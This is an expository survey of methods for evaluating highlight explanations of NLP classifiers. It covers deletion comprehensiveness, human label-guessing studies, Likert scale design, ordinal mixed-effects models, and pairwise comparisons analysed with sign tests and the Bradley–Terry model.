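Repeated evidence in a text makes deletion comprehensiveness a poor measure of coverage. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a text in which "great" appears more than once and the highlight marks only one occurrence. The highlight is a valid justification, but the classifier may have used another "great", and deleting the marked one can't show whether it did. In their view, a highlight can be valid without being comprehensive, and researchers ask for comprehensiveness because it makes faithfulness measurable.

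### Deletion scores and agreement with people

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found that explanation methods that do well on deletion comprehensiveness often agree less with human annotators. They compared ordinary token highlights with highlights of related pairs of tokens and related pairs of phrases on fact-checking and natural language inference, where the classifier has to relate two pieces of text. A pair might link a name in a claim to the same name in the evidence. The study is now a chapter of Jingyi Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

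The classifiers were BERT and BART, both fairly small by current standards. For each type of highlight, Sun and colleagues masked the same number of the most important tokens and recorded how often the predicted label changed, not how far its probability fell. Across twelve combinations of dataset, classifier and explanation method, single tokens had the highest deletion comprehensiveness seven times, pairs of tokens five times, and pairs of phrases never. However, both types of pair agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did, and single tokens often did worse than a random selection.

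The thesis suggests that phrases include extra words that make them coherent to people but do not affect the prediction. That is plausible, but part of the advantage may come from the annotations. People had not marked single tokens in the fact-checking data, so Sun and colleagues extracted tokens from pairs that people had annotated, which could favour methods that also look for pairs. They also measured overlap and did not ask anyone to rate coverage, so it is unknown how readers would have judged the highlights.

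The benchmark results of DeYoung and colleagues show a similar pattern for single tokens, with exceptions. They ranked tokens by attention, by gradient and by LIME, deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the falls in probability. For film reviews, LIME had the highest deletion comprehensiveness, at 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. Attention agreed best with the human rationales, scoring 0.417 on a measure that reaches 1 when every human-marked token ranks above all the others. LIME scored 0.280, only slightly above the random ranking's 0.259. LIME was best on both measures for two of the seven datasets, but on the other five, attention agreed best with people and another method had the highest deletion comprehensiveness. This trade-off is presumably weaker where a classifier relies on the same words as people do.

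### Guessing the label from the highlighted words

Researchers can also test a highlight by having people guess the label from the highlighted words alone, rather than asking for their opinion of the highlight. The guesses are easy to score, and nobody has to define "important evidence".

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Sarthak Jain and colleagues ran this test on film reviews and on a reading comprehension task, where people decided whether an answer to a question was true. They used 100 texts for each method. For each extract, they compared the three annotators' majority guess with the correct label, not with the classifier's prediction.

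"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" compared two systems that classify a text using only an extract from it. The paper's own system, FRESH, trains the part that selects words separately from the part that classifies them, whereas an older system by Tao Lei and colleagues trains both together. The table shows the results for film reviews, where the systems selected about 30% of the text.

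| Source of the extract | Correct guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 |
| FRESH, one unbroken passage | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 |
| Lei's system, one unbroken passage | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 |
| Lei's system, separate words | 84% | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Random, one unbroken passage | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 |
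| Random, separate words | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 |

For film reviews, the 88% success rate is only slightly higher than the 84% for random passages of the same length. Reviewers express their opinion in many places, so almost any long passage reveals it. On the reading comprehension task, people guessed correctly 57% of the time from passages chosen by Lei's system, compared with 65% from random passages. People found the passages from Lei's system easier to read than the human extracts but guessed less accurately from them.

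Very short highlights can fail this test even if they are enough for a classifier. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people guessed the model's label for film reviews from extracts of different lengths. With 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. The benefit of showing more text began to level off at around 40% of the review.

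In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues used smaller extracts and more methods. They applied seven explanation methods and a random baseline to a BERT classifier, using 100 film reviews and 100 news articles that it had classified correctly. Crowd workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original positions, with dots for the hidden words, and could answer "I don't know". Five workers did each task, and the majority answer counted. Each score below is the average percentage of texts that workers identified correctly, weighted towards the shorter extracts. The last column shows deletion comprehensiveness on film reviews, which Lu and colleagues took from an earlier study.

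| Method | Film reviews | News articles | Deletion comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 0.17 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-times-input | 52.1 | 71.5 | 0.06 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 0.32 |

LIME had the highest deletion comprehensiveness but was no better than random words at helping people guess. It may find words that matter to the classifier but mean little to people. However, the deletion figures come from different experiments, and Lu and colleagues ran LIME with default settings. A result so close to random could also mean that LIME worked badly in their experiment. To tell which, they would have needed to run the deletion test on the highlights the workers saw.

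Showing workers more words did not always help them guess a review's label. They correctly labeled one negative review from its top 5 and top 10 words but mislabeled it from its top 20, 30 and 40. With integrated gradients, this kind of reversal occurred at least once for 28 of the 100 film reviews. Words such as "well" can mislead out of context, so adding words to a highlight can improve its coverage and still make the label harder to guess.

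Lu and colleagues repeated the study with texts that the classifier had got wrong, and people identified far fewer of the correct labels. Some of these texts were hard to label. For news articles, even accuracy with 40 random words fell from 73% to 24%. The scores are also difficult to interpret, because if a highlight accurately shows the words that led the classifier to the wrong label, people may well guess that label too, and the study counts this as a failure.

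A guessing test measures sufficiency for people, which can differ sharply from sufficiency for the classifier. Nearly everyone who saw only "wonderful" and "happy" would guess that the Odeon review is positive, but the invented classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.43 from those words. If the only word shown were "Odeon", people could only guess at random, while the classifier would be almost as confident as before.

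The test doesn't measure coverage. "Wonderful" by itself would probably score as well as highlight A, although it omits "happy", because more evidence can't raise a highlight's score once it contains enough for people to guess the label. A better test of coverage would hide the highlighted words and show the rest, as the deletion test does for the classifier. If people can still guess the label, the highlight has missed some evidence. Even this test would not match a coverage rating exactly. With highlight A hidden, readers of the Odeon review would still see that the plot is thin, "but the acting is" followed by a gap. Many would guess positive because of "but", though few of them would say that the highlight should have included that word.

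## Rating highlights on a Likert scale

Raters can misunderstand the question or the answer options in a Likert item, and researchers can't detect this from the score alone. A study of highlights needs at least three items, one each for reasonableness, coverage and superfluous tokens. It also needs a way to tell what counts as a good score.

### Writing the questions

Each item should ask about one thing. Besides their two-part plausibility item, Muscato and colleagues used a "complexity" item that asked whether the explanation made the decision easier to understand and whether it was "clear, concise, and helpful for identifying potential errors or biases". Highlight B of the Odeon review is concise and could help someone spot a bias, but few people would call it clear, so a 3 would not show how the rater judged each quality.

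Raters need separate items for whether the highlights cover the important words and whether they include superfluous ones. *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, uses two similar items: "All important information is present in the summary" and "Only important information is in the summary." Raters scored each from 1 to 100.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) also used separate scales in *DUTRUST*. They built a set of 3,004 Chinese texts for testing sentiment classifiers and had annotators mark the tokens that supported each label. Other annotators then scored these human rationales, not a classifier's highlights, on three scales.

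| Score | Sufficiency | Understandability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot support the label | Incomprehensible | Includes redundant tokens |
| 2 | Not sure | Difficult to understand | Includes disturbances |
| 3 | Can support the label | Understandable | Not sure |
| 4 | (not used) | Easy to understand | Concise |

A rationale passed if it had the top score for sufficiency and compactness and at least a 3 for understandability. Annotators corrected the rest and scored them again until they all passed.

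Each of the three questions has its own scale with every point described, but on the compactness scale a rater who is unsure gives a 3, which counts as better than a definite complaint. Wang and colleagues also defined a rationale as compact only if removing any token would change the prediction or make it hard to reach. Highlight A would not meet this definition, because "wonderful" is enough without "happy". To handle such cases, they let annotators mark several independent rationales for one text, so "wonderful" and "happy" could be two rationales. In a study of coverage, both words belong in one highlight, so the item on superfluous tokens should ask whether each word is evidence, not whether the label would be clear without it.

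### Writing the answers

An anchor is the description attached to a point on the scale. Muscato and colleagues described only 1 and 5, so raters had to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 4 meant. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people judged how plausible an answer to a question was on a scale with all five points labelled, from "Impossible" to "Very Likely". According to the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, the choice between these approaches depends on how complex the concept is and how well the respondents read. For coverage, describing every point seems worth the extra reading, because "fairly complete" is vague unless the anchor specifies how much may be missing.

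Evidence on how many points a scale should have comes mostly from surveys and health questionnaires, and *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) describes it as often mixed. A review by Cox, summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, concludes that two or three points are too few and that more than nine bring no benefit. Cox prefers an odd number if a neutral position makes sense. More points can make scores more reliable. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four points and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. But even seven points are hard to describe in distinct words, as *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* notes, so five is a sensible compromise.

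If a Likert scale has too few points, most scores can end up at the top. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated the plausibility of written explanations from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 before a change in the models' training and 2.88 after. These ratings were enough to check that the training had done no obvious damage, but the scale left almost no room to show an improvement.

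Raters also need a way to say that they cannot judge. In *What the DAAM* (2022), people rated how relevant a word was to a highlighted area of an image, with two extra options for poor images and missing objects. Researchers should keep such answers off the numerical scale and report how often raters chose them. They should not convert them to 3, because 3 means "about half the evidence", which is a judgement these raters did not make.

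Raters could answer the following two questions for the Odeon review. The instructions would say that the label may be wrong and that other words might be equally acceptable. They would also tell raters to use the rest of the text to understand the highlighted words, but to give no credit for words outside the highlight.

| Score | Reasonableness: "How well do the highlighted words support the label shown?" | Coverage: "How much of the important evidence for the label shown does the highlight include?" |
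|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all: they are irrelevant or point to another label | None of it |
| 2 | Slightly: the connection is weak or takes guesswork | Some, but most is missing |
| 3 | Partly: they suggest this label but could fit another | About half |
| 4 | Well: they support the label, with a small reservation | Most: only minor evidence is missing |
| 5 | Clearly: they are good evidence for the label | All: nothing important is missing |
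| No score | I cannot tell | I cannot tell / The text contains no evidence for this label |

A third item would be "How many of the highlighted words are not evidence for the label shown?" The answers could run from 1 ("all or nearly all") through "more than half", "about half" and "a few" to 5 ("none"), so that a high score is good on all three items. The instructions must also specify how to treat small words such as "is" in "acting is wonderful", or raters will make up their own rules.

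### Controls that give a score meaning

An average reasonableness score of 3.6 is unimpressive if random highlights of the same texts score 3.4, but very good if random highlights score 1.8 and human highlights score 3.8. A study should therefore include both random and human highlights, in the same layout and with the same number of highlighted tokens as the method under test.

Random highlights won't all deserve a 1, because 31 of the 136 possible pairs of words from the 17-word Odeon review include "wonderful" or "happy". Human highlights won't all get a 5 either, since people differ in what they mark. The people who make the human highlights should not also rate them, and should mark evidence for the label that the raters will see.

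Hidden repeats, where a rater sees the same text and highlight again much later, show how stable the scores are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But two random scores on a five-point scale are within one point of each other 52% of the time, so researchers should also report exact matches.

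Two annotators were less consistent when they rescored 250 texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025). Each annotator's second scores correlated only moderately with their first. They changed their scores most on texts they had originally disagreed about, so the texts chosen for repeat rating should include difficult ones.

Attention checks are items with an obvious answer. *What the DAAM* asked workers to rate how punctuation marks related to an image, removed those who did not choose one of the two opt-out answers, and rejected fewer than 2% of the tasks. In a study of highlights, a highlighted full stop could serve as a check, with an expected reasonableness score of 1. A highlight like "Odeon" would be a poor check, because a careful rater might know something about the cinema.

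Raters can also fail a check because the task is too hard. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers looked for errors in short summaries, with a bonus for passing two checks. 24% passed. Many had marked correct information as an error, and the researchers suspected that workers gave up looking for it because the source texts were so long. When three quarters of the raters fail, researchers should probably redesign the task before trusting the raters who passed.

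The last control is a set of texts that the classifier labeled wrongly. Muscato and colleagues mixed all four combinations of right or wrong label and good or bad highlight. This helps show whether raters are scoring the highlight or only the label. If a good highlight for a wrong label scores as low as a bad one, the raters are probably scoring the label. Some drop is legitimate, though, because a text usually contains less evidence for a wrong label. Ratings of human highlights made for the same wrong label show how large a drop to expect.

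### What an average hides

Suppose five raters give one highlight 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, and another 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both average 3.4, but the medians are 3 and 5. All five raters find the first highlight acceptable. Three think the second is excellent and two think it is useless, perhaps because those two noticed a flaw or understood the question differently.

Likert ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 3, but the distance between them is unknown. Averaging treats all the distances as equal. Suppose two highlights both average 3.4, the first from only 3s and 4s, and the second from 60% 5s and 40% 1s. If the step from 4 to 5 were really twice as large as the others, the 5s would count as 6s, and the second highlight's average would rise to 4.0. If the step from 1 to 2 were twice as large instead, the 1s would count as 0s, and its average would fall to 3.0. The first highlight's average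 would stay at 3.4 in both cases.

The same thing can happen when researchers compare two systems. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows mathematically that averaging can reverse the raters' true preference. It cites an earlier survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the distances between points as equal, and only one justified doing so. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data still assumed meaningful distances between values. They note that some researchers defend averaging across several related items, but that researchers broadly agree against averaging responses to a single item.

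The simplest remedy is to report how many ratings fell on each point, separately for each method, each control, and right and wrong labels. Muscato and colleagues did this for two posts. On one, four raters gave a plausibility score of 4 and one gave a 3. On the other, a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the scores were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reporting only the average of 2.8 would make the highlight look mediocre and hide the raters' disagreement about whether it explained anything.

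The distribution of ratings also shows when a scale isn't working. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence and for lack of repetition. The coherence scores were well spread out, but most repetition scores were 7, and they hardly distinguished between the systems.

### Adjusting for lenient and strict raters

Some raters consistently give higher scores than others. Annotators in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) gave yes-or-no labels, and a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

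Such differences can distort a comparison of explanation methods. Suppose a lenient rater would give LIME's highlight a 5 and integrated gradients' highlight a 4, and a strict rater would give them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer LIME's highlight, but if the lenient rater sees only the one from integrated gradients and the strict rater sees only LIME's, integrated gradients scores higher, 4 to 3. Each rater should therefore score highlights from every method in equal proportions. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores also helps, but it again assumes equal distances between points on the scale, and it treats a rater who happened to receive worse highlights as if they were strict.

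An ordinal mixed-effects model avoids both problems. It assumes that each rater has an underlying impression of the highlight on a continuous scale, and that cutpoints divide this scale into the five possible ratings. For a rating of k or lower, the model is

P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − β − u − v)

Here τₖ is the cutpoint between scores k and k + 1, and β is the effect of the explanation method relative to a reference, such as random highlights, for which β is 0. The term u is the rater's leniency, and v is the text's tendency to receive high scores. The model treats u and v as draws from normal distributions with mean zero and estimates the spread of each. F(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

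For example, suppose an average rater judging an average text gives random highlights a 1 in 10% of cases and a 2 in another 15%. The first two cutpoints are then −1.28 and −0.67, because 10% and 25% of the curve lie below those values. If a method has a β of 0.5, the chance of a 1 or a 2 falls from 25% to 12%. For the same method, the chance is 43% with a strict rater (u = −1) and under 2% with a lenient rater (u = +1). In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the effects together from all the ratings.

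Differences between raters can be larger than the effect under study. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed data from 30 people who rated the physical demand of exercising with three kinds of display table. The largest difference between the self-adjusting table and either of the others was 0.76, while the standard deviation between participants was 1.37.

The model can also let the effect of a method vary by rater and by text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used such an ordinal model to analyze participants' ratings of statements generated by several language models, because participants might prefer different models and a model might do better on some questions than on others. In a highlighting study, one rater may prefer short highlights and another long ones. Leaving this variation out of the model can make the results look more certain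 than they are.

The basic model assumes that a method shifts all impressions by the same amount, so a method that raises ratings should get more high ratings and fewer low ones. A method that gets more 5s and also more 1s breaks this assumption. Extensions of the model can allow for this, but researchers will only know to use them if they look at the distributions of ratings first.

### Whether separate items measure separate things

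Three questions don't guarantee three kinds of information. A rater who likes a highlight may give it high scores for everything.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found a strong tendency of this kind in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, though they studied counterfactual explanations rather than highlights. These explanations show how an input would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer, such as calling a mushroom poisonous instead of edible. The inputs were tables of features rather than text. Each of the 167 participants saw 12 of 85 explanations and answered five questions about each, on a four-point scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No" with a separate "I don't know" option.

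The five questions were whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items vary together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88. For five items, this implies an average correlation between items of about 0.6. A single dimension accounted for 74.1% of the variation, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five scores into one.

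They concluded that the items measured one coherent notion of quality. That may be right, but the accuracy item was about the prediction rather than the explanation, and its ratings still correlated with those for the other four. The correlation may therefore reflect raters' general approval. Lenient raters, who give high scores on every item, could also have produced part of it. And all the explanations came from one method, which may have produced few that were good in one respect and bad in another.

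People can judge whether highlights cover the necessary words separately from whether they include unnecessary ones, if the highlights differ enough. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), annotators chose between heat maps from a standard network and a modified one, rather than rating them on a Likert scale. The maps shade each word by its attention weight. Annotators preferred the modified network's map for 64.9% of business reviews when asked which one highlighted all the necessary words, and for 89.5% when asked which one left out unnecessary words. This gap makes sense, because the standard network gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation in these reviews and the modified one gave 3.1%. The two figures were closer on a set of simple reading questions, at 95.8% and 99.0%.

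Researchers can test their own items with highlights designed to score high on some items and low on others. In the Odeon review, highlighting only "happy" should score high for reasonableness and low for coverage. Highlighting the entire review should score high for coverage and low on the item about superfluous words. If raters' scores for the three items still rise and fall together, the items have measured general approval, and reporting them as three separate results would be misleading.

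### Automatic metrics and ratings

Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so an automatic metric that predicted them would be useful. Liedeker and colleagues compared their ratings with seven common metrics for counterfactual explanations. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31, or about 9% of the variation. The trust score compares how close the changed input is to training examples of its predicted class and to those of the nearest other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. One of these six metrics is loosely related to deletion comprehensiveness, because it measures how much of the classifier's reliance on its most important features the explanation accounts for.

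The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics of how much the input had changed correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity levels, three metrics correlated positively with several ratings, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Combining metrics barely helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in several types of prediction model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average would.

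The direction of the mushroom result is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues interpret it as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But on their scale 1 meant "Definitely Yes", and they do not mention reversing the scores. If the scores were not reversed, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred larger changes.

The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Its results give good reason to doubt that any of these metrics could replace ratings of counterfactual explanations, but weaker relationships may exist. Testing whether deletion comprehensiveness predicts coverage ratings of highlights would require a separate study.

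## Choosing between two highlights

In a pairwise study, raters see two highlights of the same text and choose the better one. A rater who cannot decide whether a highlight deserves a 3 or a 4 may still see at once that it is better than another. Differences in strictness between raters also matter less, because each rater judges both highlights by the same standard.

### Setting up a fair comparison

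Both highlights must belong to the same text and explain the same label. Raters should also be told what "better" means, with a question such as "Which highlight better supports the label shown?" or "Which highlight includes more of the important evidence for the label shown?" In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, annotators asked which heat maps were better overall preferred the modified network's for 72.3% of business reviews, which is between the figures already given for necessary words (64.9%) and unnecessary words (89.5%). An overall question combines such qualities in unknown proportions.

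Raters should not know which method produced which highlight. The left-right order should be random for each rater and text, because a method that always appears on the left gains extra wins if undecided raters tend to choose the left.

The two highlights should also contain the same number of tokens. Highlights A and B of the Odeon review are not a fair pair, because A marks two words ("wonderful" and "happy") and B marks only "Odeon". B would need its next-best token as well. Even when the numbers are equal, a rater may choose one highlight because it is easier to read. For example, the phrase "Acting is wonderful" is easier to read than the scattered words "wonderful", "left" and "happy". If this matters, researchers can show only whole phrases, or only separate words, for both methods.

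Finally, researchers must decide whether to allow ties. Ties let raters avoid difficult decisions, but without them, raters with no preference have to guess. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* let annotators skip unclear texts, but its percentages for the two networks always add up to 100, so readers cannot tell how many texts were skipped.

A rater's choice between two highlights does not show whether either one is good. If one highlight of the Odeon review marks "Seen" and "at" and another marks "acting" and "left", most raters would probably choose the second, though it is poor evidence for a positive label. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) warn in *To Rate or Not To Rate* that comparing "poor" with "very poor" can produce a big difference in pairwise results. A tie is just as ambiguous, since both highlights could be excellent or both could be useless. Letting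 raters choose between "both good" and "both poor" when they see a tie would recover some of this information.

### Highlights from a classifier trained on human rationales

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) used pairwise choices to test whether training a classifier on human rationales improves its explanations. The study trained two similar neural networks on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked. Each network gives every sentence a weight and uses the weighted sentences to classify the review. The "rationale model" learned these weights from the human markings, while the "attention model" learned them without the markings.

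The highlight for each network was the three sentences with the largest weights, from reviews that averaged 32 sentences. The study therefore compared sentences, not tokens. The highlights also came from two different classifiers rather than from two explanation methods applied to the same classifier. The rationale model classified 90% of 200 test reviews correctly, and the attention model 88.5%. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 reviews that both models classified correctly.

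Crowd workers saw a review's label and two copies of the review in random order, each with sentences highlighted by a different network. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or "Equal", and briefly explained their choice. They also answered a gold question, which has a known correct answer, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. At least two of the remaining workers had to agree on each review. Three workers were enough for more than 90% of the reviews, and adding a fourth produced agreement on the rest.

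The rationale model won 43.47% of the comparisons, the attention model won 20.48%, and 36.14% were ties. The researchers then compared the attention model with three sentences chosen at random. The table converts their percentages into numbers of reviews. (72 out of 166 is actually 43.37%, so the published 43.47% is probably a misprint.)

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
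|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale model and attention model | 72 | 34 | 60 |
| Attention model and random sentences | 95 | 26 | 45 |

The rationale model won about twice as often as it lost but did not win a majority of the reviews. Some ties are unsurprising, because the two networks shared at least one highlighted sentence in about two thirds of the reviews. In Strout and colleagues' examples, the attention model chose more sentences about the plot, which reveal less about the reviewer's opinion.

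Sentence length may also have influenced the workers. Both highlights contained three sentences but different amounts of text. For one positive review, the rationale model's top sentence had five words ("the performances are absolutely breathtaking"), while the attention model's had 21.

The comparison with random sentences gives some idea of absolute quality. Workers judged the random sentences as good as or better than the attention model's for 71 of the 166 reviews (43%). Strout and colleagues did not compare the rationale model with random sentences, or either model with sentences marked by people, so the results do not show how much the models could still improve.

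Strout and colleagues also had too few cases to draw a conclusion about reviews that both networks misclassified. In these reviews, the rationale model's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while more of the attention model's supported the correct one. A worker asked which highlight best supports the label shown should choose the rationale model's in such cases, even though the attention model's might alert a reader to the mistake.

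### The sign test and the problem of ties

A sign test shows whether chance could easily explain a result such as 72 wins to 34. It leaves out the ties and assumes that each of the other 106 reviews was equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 · [C(106, 72) + C(106, 73) + … + C(106, 106)] / 2¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.0003

where C(106, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews out of 106. Chance alone would produce such a split about three times in 10,000. The test uses one majority verdict per review. Entering every worker's vote separately would treat three opinions about the same review as independent results and make p too small.

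Excluding ties, the rationale model's share of wins is 68%, which covers only the reviews where workers saw a difference. The p-value would be the same with 60 ties or 6,000, so a study should always report how many ties there were.

Some researchers count a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the score 102 to 64. The rationale model's share then falls to 61% and p rises to about 0.004, because its lead is still 38 reviews but out of 166 instead of 106.

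Forcing workers to choose could have changed the result more. If they had no preference in the 60 tied reviews and had guessed, the rationale model would usually have finished with between 95 and 109 wins out of 166, with p between about 0.07 and below 0.0001. Guesses add noise, which can hide a real difference. But if workers had slight preferences in the tied reviews, the attention model would have needed to win at least 49 of the 60 to erase the rationale model's lead.

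Ties may also depend more on the texts than on the methods. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of comparisons between chatbots, in which 30 to 40% of the results were ties. In a sample from one collection, ties were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap in overall strength between the two chatbots made almost no difference. Similarly, any sensible method will highlight the only opinion word in a short review, so a tie on that review does not show that the methods are equally good on harder texts.

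### Ranking three or more methods

With three methods there are three pairs to compare, and the results need to be combined into one ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a positive strength s and assumes that

P(method i beats method j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A method with twice the strength of another should therefore win two thirds of the comparisons between them. In this invented example, raters compare integrated gradients, LIME and random highlights, with 30 texts for each pair of methods.

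| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Score with ties halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 17 | 7 | 6 | 20–10 |
| LIME and random | 16 | 6 | 8 | 20–10 |
| Integrated gradients and random | 22 | 4 | 4 | 24–6 |

Integrated gradients has 44 wins in total, LIME has 30 and random highlights have 16. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, gives a simple way to find the strengths. It starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

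new sᵢ = wᵢ / sum over the other methods j of nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

where wᵢ is the number of wins for method i, with ties counted as half, and nᵢⱼ is the number of times raters compared i with j. After each round, it rescales the strengths so that they add up to 1. Starting from one third each, the first round gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Further rounds bring the values to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. The model then predicts that integrated gradients beats LIME 67% of the time and random highlights 80% of the time, exactly as in the table. Real results rarely fit so well.

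Only the ratios between strengths are meaningful, so it makes sense to set the strength of random highlights to 1 and report the others relative to it. Researchers can use an extension of the model, such as Davidson's, that treats ties as a separate outcome instead of counting each tie as half a win for each side.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single order underlies all the choices. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, this means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Preferences that go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule. Raters might prefer A to B because it covers more, B to C because it is neater, and C to A because it avoids an odd word. If each of these preferences won 20 to 10, every method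 would have 30 wins and the same strength. The model would then predict a 50% win rate for each pair, although the preferred method actually won 67% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each pair as well as the strengths.

The comparisons must also link all the methods, directly or through other methods. If a method wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit. Fang and colleagues mention adding a penalty for extreme values, which keeps the estimates finite.

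### A study of highlights for summaries

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used both a test of two-way choices and the Bradley–Terry model. Its system, MExGen, explains generated text rather than a classifier's label. In the user study, MExGen shaded the sentences and phrases of a news article that had most influenced a language model's summary.

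MExGen removes parts of the article and measures how much the output changes. A summary has no single label whose probability it can track, so MExGen needs another measure. One option, "Log Prob", is based on the probability the model assigns to its original summary. Another, "BERT", measures how similar the new summary is to the original and requires only the model's output text.

The researchers recruited 96 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company and kept the answers of 88. Each participant made seven comparisons, using articles drawn at random from a set of ten. Two comparisons were between BERT and Log Prob, and three were between attribution methods: C-LIME (a variant of LIME) and two versions of SHAP. For these five, participants chose which highlight better explained how the model had generated the summary and which they preferred, or they could answer "They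 are identical". For the last two, they chose whether they preferred highlights of whole sentences or a mixture of sentences and phrases.

| Comparison | Better explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and Log Prob | BERT, 57% to 35% (significant) | BERT, 64% to 31% (significant) |
| C-LIME and L-SHAP | C-LIME, p = 0.011 (significant) | C-LIME, p = 0.007 (significant) |
| PartitionSHAP and L-SHAP | p = 0.046 (not significant) | p = 0.18 (not significant) |
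| C-LIME and PartitionSHAP | p = 0.57 (not significant) | p = 0.18 (not significant) |
| Mixed and sentences only | Not asked | Mixed, 56% to 44% (not significant) |

Running three tests makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers required p to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A p of 0.046 is therefore not significant. Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how concentrated the shading was, and no differences were significant.

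The evidence that participants found BERT's explanation better is borderline, since the 95% interval for the share who chose it runs from 50% to 65%. This share treats "identical" answers as not choosing BERT. Without them, BERT leads by 101 answers to 61, but most participants gave two of these answers, so a simple sign test would overstate the evidence.

Automatic tests had given no reason to expect a preference for BERT. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of the articles and measured the change in the output, Log Prob did well on all three measures. Automatic scores and participants' preferences also differed for the attribution methods. On the same summariser and collection of articles, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7 in the automatic test, where higher is better, and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. Yet participants clearly favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, and the Bradley–Terry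 ranking put PartitionSHAP between them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured how well people thought a method explained the model, not necessarily how faithful the method is. The study had 88 participants but used only ten articles.

### How choices compare with ratings

Choices are often more reliable than ratings. In a study of animated speakers' gestures, Wolfert and colleagues had 100 people judge videos both by choosing between two and by rating them. For the average of twelve raters, reliability was 0.77 with choices and 0.62 with ratings. But both approaches detected the large difference in quality between two methods of generating gestures, and participants did not significantly prefer either approach.

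In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by choosing between paintings and by rating them, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on choices (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on ratings (0.697). The experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, but choices still produced higher agreement when the researchers compared equal numbers of judgements.

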